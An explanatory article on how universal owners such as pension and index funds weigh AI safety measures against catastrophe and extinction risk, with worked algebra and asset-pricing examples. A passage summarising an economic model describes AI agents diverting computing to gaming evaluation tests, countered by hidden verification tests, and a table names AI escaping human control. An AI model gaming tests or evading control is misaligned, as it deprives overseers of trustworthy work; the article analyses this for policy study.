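# Universal owners and the risk of AI catastrophe

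## What is a universal owner, and why might it care about harms an AI company ignores?

A universal owner is an investor whose holdings are so broad that its returns depend on the whole economy more than on any one company. Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds, such as Norway's) are the usual examples. Since the 1990s, economists, lawyers and pension advisers have argued that such investors have a financial reason to restrain companies that damage other companies, because the investors own those too. The argument bears on artificial intelligence because much of the harm people fear from it would fall outside the company that caused it.

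Suppose a company listed on a stock exchange sells an AI system that several hundred other listed companies use to handle payments and orders. Further testing would cost the developer $50 million. Without it, there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault will halt the customers' business for some days and cost them $5 billion in total, an expected loss of $500 million. Under its contracts, the developer owes them nothing for lost business. Leaving aside the risk of losing customers, a shareholder who owns only the developer has no reason to want the tests. But a pension fund that owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every customer would pay $500,000 for the tests through its stake in the developer and save an expected $5 million through its other stakes.

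Economists call the customers' loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others and so stays out of the company's accounts. A company internalizes a cost when it bears that cost and therefore counts it in its decisions. Governments and courts ordinarily try to make companies internalize harm through regulation, taxes and liability. Pressure from shareholders who already bear the cost would be another way to do this, and it would matter most where the law leaves gaps.

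### Why spreading money does not remove every risk

Funds own so many companies to diversify, which means spreading money over many assets so that gains in some offset losses in others. If a fund has a thousand equal holdings and one collapses, the fund loses only 0.1 percent, so the risk of a single company failing is called diversifiable. Owning more companies would not help in a deep recession, which lowers the value of most of them at once. This economy-wide risk is what finance texts call systematic risk.

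Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of n different shares. Each share's return has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it swings), and any two returns have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. By a standard formula, the variance of the fund's return is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ², which approaches ρσ² as n grows. Adding holdings cannot push the variance below ρσ², so a very broad fund cares about anything that raises ρ, including a company whose mistakes can hurt hundreds of others.

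### From the saver to the company

Two institutions usually stand between a saver and the companies their money is invested in. A teacher, for example, pays into a pension fund, which is an asset owner, meaning a body that holds savings for others. The pension fund hires a fund manager, which buys shares with the money. Much of the money goes into index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to market value. The largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are known as the Big Three.

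An asset owner whose policy is to own nearly everything can still make exceptions. *Index Investing and Corporate Governance in the Age of Impunity* (Becht, 2026) lists the share indexes that large pension funds use as benchmarks. Norway's fund and CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund, use global indexes, and SpaceX would enter both indexes when it listed on the stock market. AkademikerPension, a smaller Danish fund, excluded SpaceX's share offering because of the company's governance and valuation.

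The savers in this chain often don't control the votes that come with shares. People who own shares directly can vote them, but *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Illian, 2026) cites a study finding that roughly 71% of these retail holders do not. People who save through a fund ordinarily have no vote in the companies, because the fund is the shareholder. Funds normally delegate voting to their managers, who are legally bound, as fiduciaries, to vote in the best interest of the fund's investors, according to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (Investment Company Institute, 2026), published by the US fund industry's trade body. A pension fund that holds shares in its own name can vote them itself or instruct its manager. If it buys into a pooled fund alongside other clients, the manager generally votes.

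The Big Three have begun to give some of this power back to their clients. *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* (Goswami, 2025) describes schemes in which clients pick a ready-made outlook, such as pro-environment or deferential to management, and the manager votes their shares to match. Illian notes that participation is still limited. Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the executives who decide whether to run the tests.

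Stewardship is investors' use of votes, meetings and public statements to influence companies. Katelouzou, in *Who Are Institutional Investors Really Stewards For?*, defines its core as the use of investment power on behalf of others, and points out that a step that lowers risk for a whole portfolio may cost a particular company money. Several parties can stand between a company and the people whose money is invested in it, so it is easy to confuse the party that bears the loss with the party that votes. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, therefore keeps "universal owner" for pension funds, endowments and similar institutions, and proposes "universal manager" for the large diversified firms they hire. In Quigley's view, the managers' incentives discourage action on climate change and other catastrophic risks, even where their clients' incentives favour it.

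### How much of the market they hold

Nobody publishes a count of universal owners, but the growth of index-based ownership indicates the trend. Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani (2026), in *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms*, classified investors around the world by the pattern of their holdings. Index-based investors owned 3.0% of the world's stock-market value at the start of 2004 and 16.9% at the end of 2023. Over the same period, the number of companies in which they held at least 10% of the shares rose from 232 to about 5,300, half of them outside the United States. This measure includes funds that track a single industry, which are not universal owners, and excludes pension funds that choose their shares but still hold shares in thousands of companies.

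Index funds that invest mainly in American shares held 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11% ten years earlier, according to the Investment Company Institute. Brav, Lund and Zhao (2026), in *Flows, Financing Decisions, and Institutional Ownership of the U.S. Equity Market*, calculated the Big Three's combined stake from the managers' regulatory filings. At the end of 2022, Vanguard held 8.28% of the US market, BlackRock 6.98% and State Street 3.84%, or 19.1% in all. This is close to the index funds' share largely by coincidence, since it includes money the Big Three manage in other ways and excludes other firms' index funds. Their combined stake in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was 20.5%. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, gives a more recent figure of roughly 20% of the market.

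The Big Three's share of votes is larger than their share of stock because many other shareholders never vote. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* that the Big Three cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies and could reach 40% within two decades. That forecast now looks high. Brav and colleagues found that State Street's stake had been flat for nearly a decade, that BlackRock's one big jump came from buying a rival in 2009, and that the flow of new money into Vanguard had slowed sharply.

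### How the idea developed

*Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (Hansen and Lott, 1996) provides the core economic argument. It argues that when companies affect one another's value, diversified shareholders want them to maximize the value of the whole portfolio, rather than each maximizing its own value as in the textbook account. This applies to any effect on another company's value, including effects that work through prices. The same logic therefore favours both cleaner factories and gentler competition between rivals, so what benefits the portfolio may not benefit the public.

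In the same year, Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American writers on corporate governance, applied the idea to pension funds in their book *Watching the Watchers*. Urwin (2011), in *Pension Funds as Universal Owners*, credits them with the first use of the term "universal owner". They observed that a pension fund can care about pollution, vocational education and retraining, whereas the owner of a single company would see these as costs that put the company behind its competitors.

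James Hawley and Andrew Williams then argued that such owners had become the norm. In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997), they reported that by the 1990s pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions owned over half the shares of the thousand largest US corporations. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) called these institutions universal owners because they were so widely diversified, and sketched a growing role for them in public policy. But by 2011 relatively few funds promoted the approach, which Urwin attributed partly to short-term targets and partly to the difficulty of expressing and checking the financial case.

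All of this concerned costs that companies impose in the ordinary course of business, but the 2008 financial crisis drew attention to the possibility that one company's failure could bring down the others. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), give the example of a bank with $1 million of equity. A manager owns half the bank, and diversified shareholders own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can take a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $333,000 and a 10% chance of wiping out the bank. On average the gamble earns the bank's owners about $200,000 (0.9 × $333,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000), or $100,000 for each half. But suppose the bank's failure would also pull the whole market down by 10%. The diversified shareholders would then lose $10 million on their other shares, and because the chance of failure is 10%, their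 average loss on those shares is $1 million. On average, then, the gamble leaves them $900,000 worse off, while the manager is still $100,000 better off.

The bank's share price would still rise. A diversified investor who sells the bank's shares gives up the expected $100,000 gain and still faces the expected $1 million loss on everything else, so holding the shares is better than selling them. If an AI developer can do comparable damage, a universal owner cannot avoid the loss by selling the developer's shares, and a rising share price does not show that the owner is better off.

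*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) applies this idea to index funds. Such a fund gains little when a better-run Burger King takes customers from McDonald's, because it owns both. Gordon argues that its managers should therefore focus on economy-wide risks, such as climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. What is new is Gordon's emphasis on risk rather than average return. Investors dislike large swings, so a fund may benefit from supporting a measure that lowers expected profits on some of its holdings if the measure makes an economy-wide loss less likely. Madison Condon's calculation that a diversified investor could gain from a deep cut in ExxonMobil's output is, as Gordon notes, strictly about average returns. Gordon expects index funds, which charge very low fees, mostly to respond to other shareholders' proposals and seldom to start campaigns,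 and critics doubt that they will do even that much.

### Which AI harms reach a universal owner

Gordon is also wary of broader claims about universal owners. The people behind a portfolio have interests beyond it, share ownership is concentrated among the wealthy, and a large part of the economy is privately held and so outside the portfolio. How closely an owner's interests match the public's therefore depends on who is harmed.

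| Who the AI harm hits | Invented example | What reaches a universal owner |
|---|---|---|
| One company | An AI agent destroys its own developer's records | A small loss, diluted by other holdings |
| Many companies | A fault in a widely used model halts its customers' business | Losses across the portfolio, perhaps far above the developer's gain |
| Workers | Employers replace staff with AI and wages fall | Possibly a gain, if profits rise |
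| The whole economy | An AI-assisted attack disables power grids and payments | A heavy loss that owning more companies cannot avoid |
| Everyone alive | AI escapes human control and humanity dies out | The loss of everything, with no market left to price it |

A universal owner's motive to prevent harm adds most to existing law when the harm falls on many companies. Courts generally award nothing for purely financial losses like those an outage causes, and Armour and Gordon name faulty software as one product outside finance that could cause such losses. They think the law has more force when an accident does direct damage. BP had recorded $42.7 billion in charges for its 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill by the end of 2013, so its shareholders had good reason to care about safety even if they owned nothing else. Liability for an AI accident that injured people or damaged property might give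 a developer's shareholders the same reason, up to the point where the damages exceeded what the developer could pay.

The owner's interest is most likely to differ from the public's over harm to workers. A fund that owns the employers may profit from lower wages, even though its own members earn them. It loses only if the harm reduces its returns through weaker spending, higher taxes or unrest.

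Catastrophe and extinction, the most severe harms, need separate treatment. A catastrophe would destroy much of the economy but leave survivors and markets, so a pension fund would still have members to pay and would record the loss in its accounts. Extinction would leave no survivors or markets, so although the fund's members have every reason to fear it, it is much less clear that the fund can count it as a financial loss.

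This raises three questions. The first is how much of the harm from AI would fall on diversified portfolios, and whether it would outweigh what those portfolios earn from AI companies' growth. The second is whether the funds and managers who hold the votes act on whatever incentive they have. The third is whether an owner who wants an AI developer to be more careful has the power to make that happen. A pension fund could stand to lose a great deal while its manager votes with the developer's board, and a founder with enough votes could overrule both the fund and the manager.

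## How much of the cost of an AI catastrophe would a diversified owner count?

How much a company and its diversified shareholders disagree about a safety measure depends on what each stands to lose, and simple algebra gives a rough estimate.

Suppose an AI developer could adopt a measure, such as longer testing or tighter security, that costs C and lowers the chance of a disaster from p to p − d. The developer's shares are worth V in total if the disaster doesn't happen and nothing if it does. On average, the company is worth (1 − p)V without the measure and (1 − p + d)V − C with it, so the measure raises the company's average value when C is less than dV.

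If the disaster would also wipe out every other company, an investor who owns a slice of all of them, in a portfolio worth M, favours the measure when C is less than dM. Society would lose more than the value of its shares, most obviously lives. If H is the full human loss expressed in money, society should want the measure whenever C is less than dH.

### Putting in numbers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its market value reached $2.01 trillion that day and closed at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so the example rounds V to $2 trillion. The Free Press Journal's *India's $5.7 Trillion Equity Market Shines Globally* (2026) puts India's share of world stock-market value at 3.6%, which implies a world total of about $158 trillion. The example rounds this down to $150 trillion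 for M. Valuing each of the more than 8.2 billion people alive at $1 million, which is purely an assumption, makes H about $8,000 trillion. The example also assumes that the measure cuts the chance of total loss by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.

| Who is deciding | What they could lose | The most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who own only the developer | V = $2 trillion | $2 billion |
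| A diversified owner | M = $150 trillion | $150 billion |
| Society | H = $8,000 trillion | $8 trillion |

The diversified owner would accept a cost 75 times as high as the company would, but only about 2% of what society would. Neither ratio depends on d, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on both. But the 2% depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life, falling to about 0.2% at $10 million per life and rising to 18% at $100,000.

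A measure costing $50 billion would save the company an expected $2 billion and the diversified owner an expected $150 billion, so the owner would support it and the company would not. If the same measure cost $1 trillion, neither would support it, even though society would gain $8 for every dollar spent. Legal liability does little to close these gaps, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

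Closing the developer down costs V, so by the same arithmetic a diversified owner would prefer closure if it lowers the chance of total loss by more than V/M, or about 1.3 percentage points. For society the threshold is V/H, or 0.025 percentage points. But if rivals would carry on with the same work, closing one developer might hardly change the risk.

It also assumes that the developer's customers lose nothing, which matters for any measure that works by delay. Suppose AI were going to add 2% a year, or $3 trillion, to the value of the portfolio. A month's delay would cost the owner about $250 billion, well over the $150 billion limit. On those numbers, a diversified owner would pay for a lot of testing but accept less than three weeks of delay.

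All these calculations use averages, which assumes the owner doesn't mind risk. Gordon's account of index funds supposes that investors dislike large swings, and such investors would pay more than dM to avoid losing everything.

Most of the AI disasters that experts consider likely would be far smaller than a total loss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, defining a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 types of risk if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

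Although these probabilities are alarming, a $100 billion loss is less than 0.07% of a $150 trillion portfolio. Cutting the chance of such a loss by ten percentage points would be worth at most $10 billion to a diversified owner, while cutting the chance of total loss by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $150 billion. The owner's incentive therefore comes mainly from the most extreme outcomes, which nobody can estimate from past data.

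### Why a small owner and a large one agree

The size of the owner's stake does not affect the result of these tests. A fund that owns 1% of every company bears 1% of the cost and receives 1% of the benefit, so it compares 0.01C with 0.01dM, and the 0.01 cancels. A saver with $15,000 in a global index fund should therefore want the same measures as a sovereign wealth fund with $2 trillion.

The mix of holdings does matter. An investor who owns a fraction a of the developer and a fraction b of everything else favours the measure when

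aC < d[aV + b(M − V)], or equivalently C < d[V + (b/a)(M − V)].

If a and b are equal, the test is the same as the diversified owner's. An investor who holds twice as large a fraction of the developer as of other companies would stop at $76 billion. A founder with almost all their wealth in the developer has a b/a close to zero and would stop at about $2 billion, like the company. A fund that owns none of the developer bears none of the cost and should favour any measure that helps, but it has no vote. Funds that track the S&P 500 were in this position in November 2026, at least in their direct holdings, because, as ABC News notes, neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had yet joined the index.

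### Who pays for the campaign

The stake cancels because the company pays for the measure, which spreads the cost over all its shareholders. Persuading the company is another matter. Research, lawyers, meetings and perhaps a contested vote all cost money, and the shareholder who runs the campaign pays the whole bill. Call it K. If the campaign has a chance r of succeeding and the shareholder owns a fraction s of everything, it is worth running only when

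K < s × r × (dM − C).

If all the diversified owners acted as one, s would be 1. The $50 billion measure would leave them $100 billion better off, so if a campaign for it had a one-in-ten chance of success, together they should be willing to spend up to $10 billion on the campaign. Acting alone, an owner of 1% of the market should spend no more than $100 million, a pension fund with $15 billion no more than $1 million, and the saver with $15,000 no more than $1.

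Suppose the campaign costs $20 million. The 1% owner would gain by running it alone. The pension fund wouldn't, but thirty funds of its size could split the cost and all gain. Each of the thirty would gain even more by letting the other twenty-nine pay, which economists call free-riding, and if enough of them try this, the campaign never starts. The 1% owner is also tempted to free-ride.

Free-riding is a familiar objection to relying on shareholders. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, accepts part of it, that institutions rarely own more than 10% of any company, but argues that large investors can form coalitions more easily because their similar portfolios give them similar interests. By the 2019 voting season, Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors who pledge to press companies for emissions targets, had 360 members with $34 trillion in assets. Members of a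 coalition can share the cost of a campaign, but each can still leave most of the work to the others.

### A worked example from the oil industry

Condon also shows how an investor might do the calculation in practice, by comparing its share of the cost with its share of the benefit.

In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Chevron and Exxon each to cut emissions by 40%. Condon assumes that each company's share price would fall by 20%, which would reduce the value of BlackRock's holdings by $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, Condon used DICE, a model of the climate and the economy built by the economist William Nordhaus, to compare business as usual with a scenario that removed 1% of industrial emissions every year until 2100. Condon added up the difference in damage over a hundred years, discounted it at 7% a year, and calculated that BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of it.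 On these numbers, BlackRock's clients would come out $3.4 billion ahead.

That margin is fairly narrow. The figures imply that BlackRock's stakes in the two companies were worth $31.5 billion, so the gain would have disappeared if the companies' share prices had fallen by 31% instead of 20%. On the other hand, a lower discount rate would make the intervention look much better, because at 7%, a dollar of damage fifty years from now counts for about three cents today.

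Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, mainly because it leaves out how supply and demand would respond. If other producers replaced the missing oil, emissions would fall by less. If they didn't, the price of oil would rise, and the two companies would recover some of their losses from their customers. Condon compares the second case to a carbon tax that oil companies collect instead of the government. AI developers that agreed to supply less could gain in the same way, so a measure that reduced supply might cost diversified owners less than it costs the public.

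An investor repeating this exercise for AI could estimate how a safety measure would affect a developer's profits, but the benefit would be much harder to estimate. DICE can roughly estimate the dollar damage from a tonne of carbon, but there is no established model for estimating how much a month of testing or a billion dollars of security would change the probability of an AI disaster.

### A rough sum for AI and its mistake

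One advocate of universal ownership, who works in finance, has made a rough estimate for AI, using guesses that the advocate describes as unchecked. The advocate assumes a 20% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI smarter than people across the board, in the coming decades, a 50% chance that the AGI would not share human goals, and a 50% chance that investors would lose everything if it did not. Multiplying the three gives a 5% chance of losing the whole portfolio. If AI companies make up a fifth of the portfolio, a 25% loss on those companies also costs 5% of the portfolio. The advocate concludes that investors should be willing to give up as much as a quarter of the value of their AI holdings to reduce the risk.

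With a $150 trillion portfolio, that comes to $7.5 trillion, fifty times the limit in the worked example. The figures differ because the sketch compares the cost with p, the whole risk, when it should use d, the amount by which the action lowers the risk. The two are equal only if the action removes the risk completely. An action that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would justify giving up 0.1% of the portfolio, or 0.5% of the AI holdings. That is $150 billion, the same limit as in the worked example.

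The sketch also mixes time periods. It states the sacrifice in percentage points of return, which investors normally measure by the year, but the 5% risk covers decades. Over twenty years, even a perfect safeguard would justify giving up only about 1.25 points a year on the AI holdings.

A pension fund that avoided both mistakes would still have to estimate d, which no investor can infer from the market. Share prices may reflect how likely investors think a disaster is, but they don't show how much a particular measure would change that likelihood.

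### When nobody in the market controls the risk

So far d has described one company's decision. The risk might instead build up from thousands of companies' decisions, each too small to notice. Pinter (2026) models this case in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In Pinter's model, firms install computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and a task that nobody authorised, such as passing evaluation tests without solving the problem behind them. The firm's owner knows the agent does this but can't directly prevent it. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, they raise the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Its probability is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total diverted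 capacity and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

The investors know all this and account for the possible loss when they value shares. But each is so small that its own investment does not noticeably change q, so each treats q as fixed, even though q rises when all of them invest more.

Pinter then compares what one more unit of capacity is worth to the investor with what it is worth to society, and splits the difference into three terms:

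- The direct-risk term reflects the higher chance of the common loss when agents have more capacity to divert.
- The incentive term arises because a likelier loss means that firms expect to keep less of their profits. Useful work then counts for less with the agents, while the reward for gaming a test stays the same, so they divert more.
- The price term works through wages. When every firm expands, they bid up the wages of the people who work alongside the AI. Useful work becomes less profitable, and again the agents divert more.

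All three terms are negative if agents divert some capacity and an extra unit of diversion leads, through higher risk, to less than one further unit. The market then builds too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. In Pinter's numerical illustration, investors install 1 unit of capacity when the best amount is about 0.86.

The households in this model are in effect universal owners, since together they own all the firms and suffer the whole loss. They still end up with too much capacity, because each firm invests to maximize its own value. They also can't necessarily infer the risk from share prices. In Pinter's benchmark, for a given level of output, today's value of a claim on profits doesn't depend on q. A common loss would shrink the payment, but people would be poorer and would value each dollar more, and the two effects cancel exactly. This result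 depends on the utility function Pinter uses, but it shows that investors can price a risk correctly without the price falling as the risk rises.

### What a very large owner would change

An owner with enough control over AI investment to move q would have reason to consider its own effect on the risk. Pinter doesn't model such an owner but does model a similar actor, an AI controller that directs the agents at a large share of firms. The controller knows that diversion endangers all its clients' profits, which encourages useful work. But it also knows that useful work raises demand for labour and so raises its clients' wage bill, which encourages diversion. The controller's share of the economy multiplies both effects, so a bigger controller isn't necessarily safer. The outcome depends on how bad the loss would be and how strongly diversion raises its probability.

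A large owner deciding how much capacity to install would probably have a similar mix of incentives. It would invest less because of the risk, as society would want, but also to hold wages down, which society has no reason to want because higher wages only move income from owners to workers. It would also count only the part of the loss that falls on profits. If wages take 60% of output, even someone who owned every firm in the economy would ignore 60% of the lost output.

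A large owner would also have to know in which sectors to cut AI investment. Pinter extends the model to two sectors, software and consumer devices, which producers combine into a final product. In the numerical example, agents divert 61% of the capacity in software and only 0.25% in devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, so the software agents return some of their capacity to it. Total diversion falls, and society gains. The market invests too little in AI for devices because device makers don't count the benefit they create in software.

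In this example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to software and worse off if it applies to devices. Charging both sectors equally still helps, but less than charging software alone. An owner that pressed every company to slow down by the same amount would therefore hold back some investment that lowers the risk.

Pinter checked 27 combinations of the agents' reward settings and found that expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them. But in 11 of those 25, total diversion also rose, and people were better off only because the extra output outweighed the extra danger. Somebody concerned mainly about catastrophe would not want the expansion in those 11 cases. The result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

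The model gives firmer support to moving money from capacity to oversight. Pinter lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work that doesn't do the job. More verification at every firm isn't always an improvement, because the extra useful work raises wages and partly undoes the effect. But if all firms shift spending from new capacity to verification, diversion and risk both fall without any loss of useful output, at least when the shift is small. A diversified owner could ask every company in the portfolio to make this shift, which is a more precise request than asking developers to spend more on safety.

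The size of the problem is uncertain. To get a rough sense of it, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply a 0.10% to 1.33% chance over a year of a common loss, meaning an event that destroys at least 5% of output. At the bottom of that range, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would eliminate the risk. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which put the chance at about 68% and 83%. These figures are guesses by language models, and Pinter presents them as exploratory.

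### What a portfolio leaves out

Listed shares are only part of what people own. *Global wealth hit a record* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that household wealth reached $570 trillion in 2025. An owner with a slice of all this wealth, including homes, land and private businesses, would pay up to $570 billion for the measure in the worked example. That is still only about 7% of society's limit.

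M is also a market price, and it can rise without anyone having more to protect. McKinsey attributes only about a fifth of the increase in wealth to new productive assets, and most of the rest to higher prices for existing assets. If share prices doubled, a diversified owner's limit would double to $300 billion, even though a disaster would kill the same number of people.

The largest cost a fund would omit is the loss of life, even among its own members. Suppose a member has $100,000 in a global index fund and values their own life at $1 million. In a disaster that killed everyone, the member would lose $1.1 million, but the fund would count only the $100,000. If the fund considered only returns, it would vote against any safety measure that cost more than $150 billion. The member should accept a limit eleven times as high, $1.65 trillion, because they pay for safety in proportion to their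 savings.

In smaller disasters, how much of the cost a diversified owner counts depends on where the harm falls. On the same assumption of $1 million per life, an event that killed a million people would cost society $1 trillion. The owner would count only the fall in the value of its holdings, which might be small if the victims lived in a poor country with few listed companies. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that AI users and the general public were most exposed to AI risks, and that developers and governments had the main responsibility for reducing them.

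A diversified owner's portfolio doesn't include the losses of people without savings. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that AGI could take many people's jobs, leaving those with little saved unable to support themselves. The share of income going to owners of capital might rise greatly at the same time, so a diversified owner could even profit.

Later generations are also left out, both from the owner's count and from H, which covers only people now alive. Adding ten future people for each living one, at the same value per life, would reduce the owner's share of the total loss from about 2% to less than 0.2%. The interests of different generations can conflict even within a pension fund. A member aged 63 pays for a safety measure through lower returns today and may draw their last pension payment before it makes any difference, while a member aged 27 can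 expect most of the benefit. Trustees who wanted to protect the older member might require an expected benefit of at least twice the cost, which would halve the fund's limit to $75 billion.

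## Can investors diversify, hedge or price the risk of extinction?

Investors can usually protect themselves against a loss more cheaply than they can prevent it. They can spread their money so that no single failure matters much, or buy something that pays out when the loss occurs. Neither works against extinction, but the second can partly work against a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

### What spreading money removes

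Suppose a saver has $100,000 in shares. Each company has an independent 2% chance each year of collapsing and leaving its shares worthless. There is also a 0.5% chance each year of an event that makes every company worthless at once. The table gives the saver's chance of losing at least half the money in one year.

| Companies held, in equal amounts | Separate collapses only | With the common event added |
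|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Less than one in a million | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.5% |

Spreading money across ten companies removes almost all the danger from separate collapses, but adding another 990 does nothing to reduce the danger from the common event. At 0.5% a year, that event has a 14% chance of happening at least once in thirty years. Separate collapses cost the saver an average of $2,000 a year whether the money is in one company or a thousand. With a thousand, the loss is usually close to $2,000, whereas with one it is usually nothing and occasionally everything.

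### Hedging a disaster that people survive

If the common event leaves survivors and working markets, some assets may keep their value through it. Thomas Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, used this idea to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe bonds over the previous century. Ordinary ups and downs seemed too mild to justify the gap, but Rietz showed that a small chance of an economic crash could, because shares would then lose much of their value and safe bonds would not.

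Critics doubted that such crashes were likely enough. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Robert Barro responded by counting 60 episodes in 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%, most of them connected with the world wars or the Great Depression. The average fall was 29%, and the chance of such an episode was about 1.7% per country per year.

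A small example shows how such a risk affects prices. Suppose the safe interest rate would be 5% if disasters were impossible, so a bond that pays a dollar next year would cost 95.2 cents. Now add a 2% chance that everyone's consumption will be 30% lower next year. People value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike swings in it. With γ = 3, a dollar in the disaster is worth 1/0.7³ = 2.92 times as much as in a normal year. The bond is then worth 95.2 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 2.92) = 98.9 cents, and the interest rate falls to 1.1%.

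People who expect to survive a disaster want savings that will last through it, so they accept very little interest on a bond that will still pay. Barro allowed for governments defaulting in some disasters, which makes the bond a weaker hedge. If an AI catastrophe disabled payment systems, people might be unable to use even their bank deposits for a while.

A hedge also needs a counterparty. If a pension fund insures itself against an AI-assisted attack on power grids, the insurer takes on the loss, and a universal owner probably has shares in the insurer. Such a contract can protect a single fund, but it can't protect diversified owners as a group to the extent that they own both sides of it.

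### AI shares as a hedge

Some investors may be using AI companies' shares as a hedge, a possibility Chen (2026) models in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline. The first draft used a simplified version of the Rietz and Barro model, according to *Prompts-to-Paper*, an online summary of the project.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. It raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before. Owners of private AI companies take the rest. Dividends on listed AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, and dividends on other shares to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest, so the household will pay a high price for them now.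 The table gives prices as multiples of the yearly dividend. The first three rows are Chen's, and the last applies Chen's formula to the extreme case.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 100% | 8.6 | 8.6 |

As the singularity becomes likelier, both groups of shares become more expensive, even though the household dreads it. The stock market can therefore rise as the danger grows. But the advantage of AI shares shrinks if some singularities end in extinction. If all of them do, the advantage disappears and both groups trade at 8.6 times dividends, compared with 9.5 times in a world with no singularity.

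The hedge is partial even when people survive, because the household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen compares the model with the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy share index that has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This gap fits the model, but growth in technology companies' profits is a simpler explanation that also fits.

Hedging can weaken the motive for prevention. In another of Chen's examples, 70% of singularities that people survive make the household richer and 30% make it poorer. A very cautious household that can't insure itself would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI development. If it could buy into all AI capital, it would let development continue. Chen warns that the general result behind this example holds only without extinction risk. Still, a universal owner already holds listed AI shares, so it is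 partly hedged and has less reason than an unhedged worker to object to AI disruption that people survive.

### Why no contract pays out on extinction

An insurance policy that pays $1 billion if AI kills everyone is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because no one would be left to collect the money. Gold, farmland and government bonds fail as hedges against extinction for the same reason.

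In the preface to the AI-written paper, Chen writes that it would be better for economists to treat consumption after extinction as undefined than as zero. The distinction matters because, under the 1/c^γ rule, an extra dollar becomes enormously valuable as consumption approaches zero, but after extinction there is nobody to receive it.

An investor can still profit from the risk of extinction if the money arrives beforehand. Someone who expects extinction could borrow $10,000 today, spend it, and promise to repay $30,000 in twenty years. A lender who expects the world to continue would earn about 5.6% a year, while the borrower doubts that the repayment date will come. An investor could also bet on a fall in share prices by selling shares short, but this pays only if prices fall and the broker settles while there is still time to use the money. These trades bring spending forward but protect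 nobody from extinction. They are of little use to a pension fund, which must pay people decades from now.

### What a yearly chance of extinction does to prices

Investors can't insure against extinction, but they can allow for it in the price they pay for an asset. Suppose a share has a yearly dividend D that grows at rate g, and investors discount future money at rate r. The dividend at time t is De^(gt), which is worth De^(gt)e^(−rt) today. Adding up these values for all future dividends gives a price of D/(r − g).

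Now suppose there is a constant yearly chance h of extinction. The chance that anyone is alive to receive the dividend at time t is e^(−ht), so each dividend is worth De^(−(r + h − g)t) today. Adding them up gives

price = D/(r + h − g).

The annual chance of extinction acts like an addition to the discount rate. If extinction is impossible, a stock with a dividend of 1, a discount rate of 6% and dividend growth of 2% is priced at 1/0.04 = 25. If the annual chance of extinction is 0.5%, the price is 1/0.045 = 22.2, or 11% lower. The same method works for other assets.

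| Asset, with r = 6% | Price if h = 0 | Price if h = 0.5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with dividends growing 4% a year | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Share with dividends growing 2% a year | 25 | 22.2 | −11% |
| Share with constant dividends | 16.7 | 15.4 | −8% |
| Bond paying 100 in thirty years | 16.5 | 14.2 | −14% |
| Bond paying 100 in one year | 94.2 | 93.7 | −0.5% |

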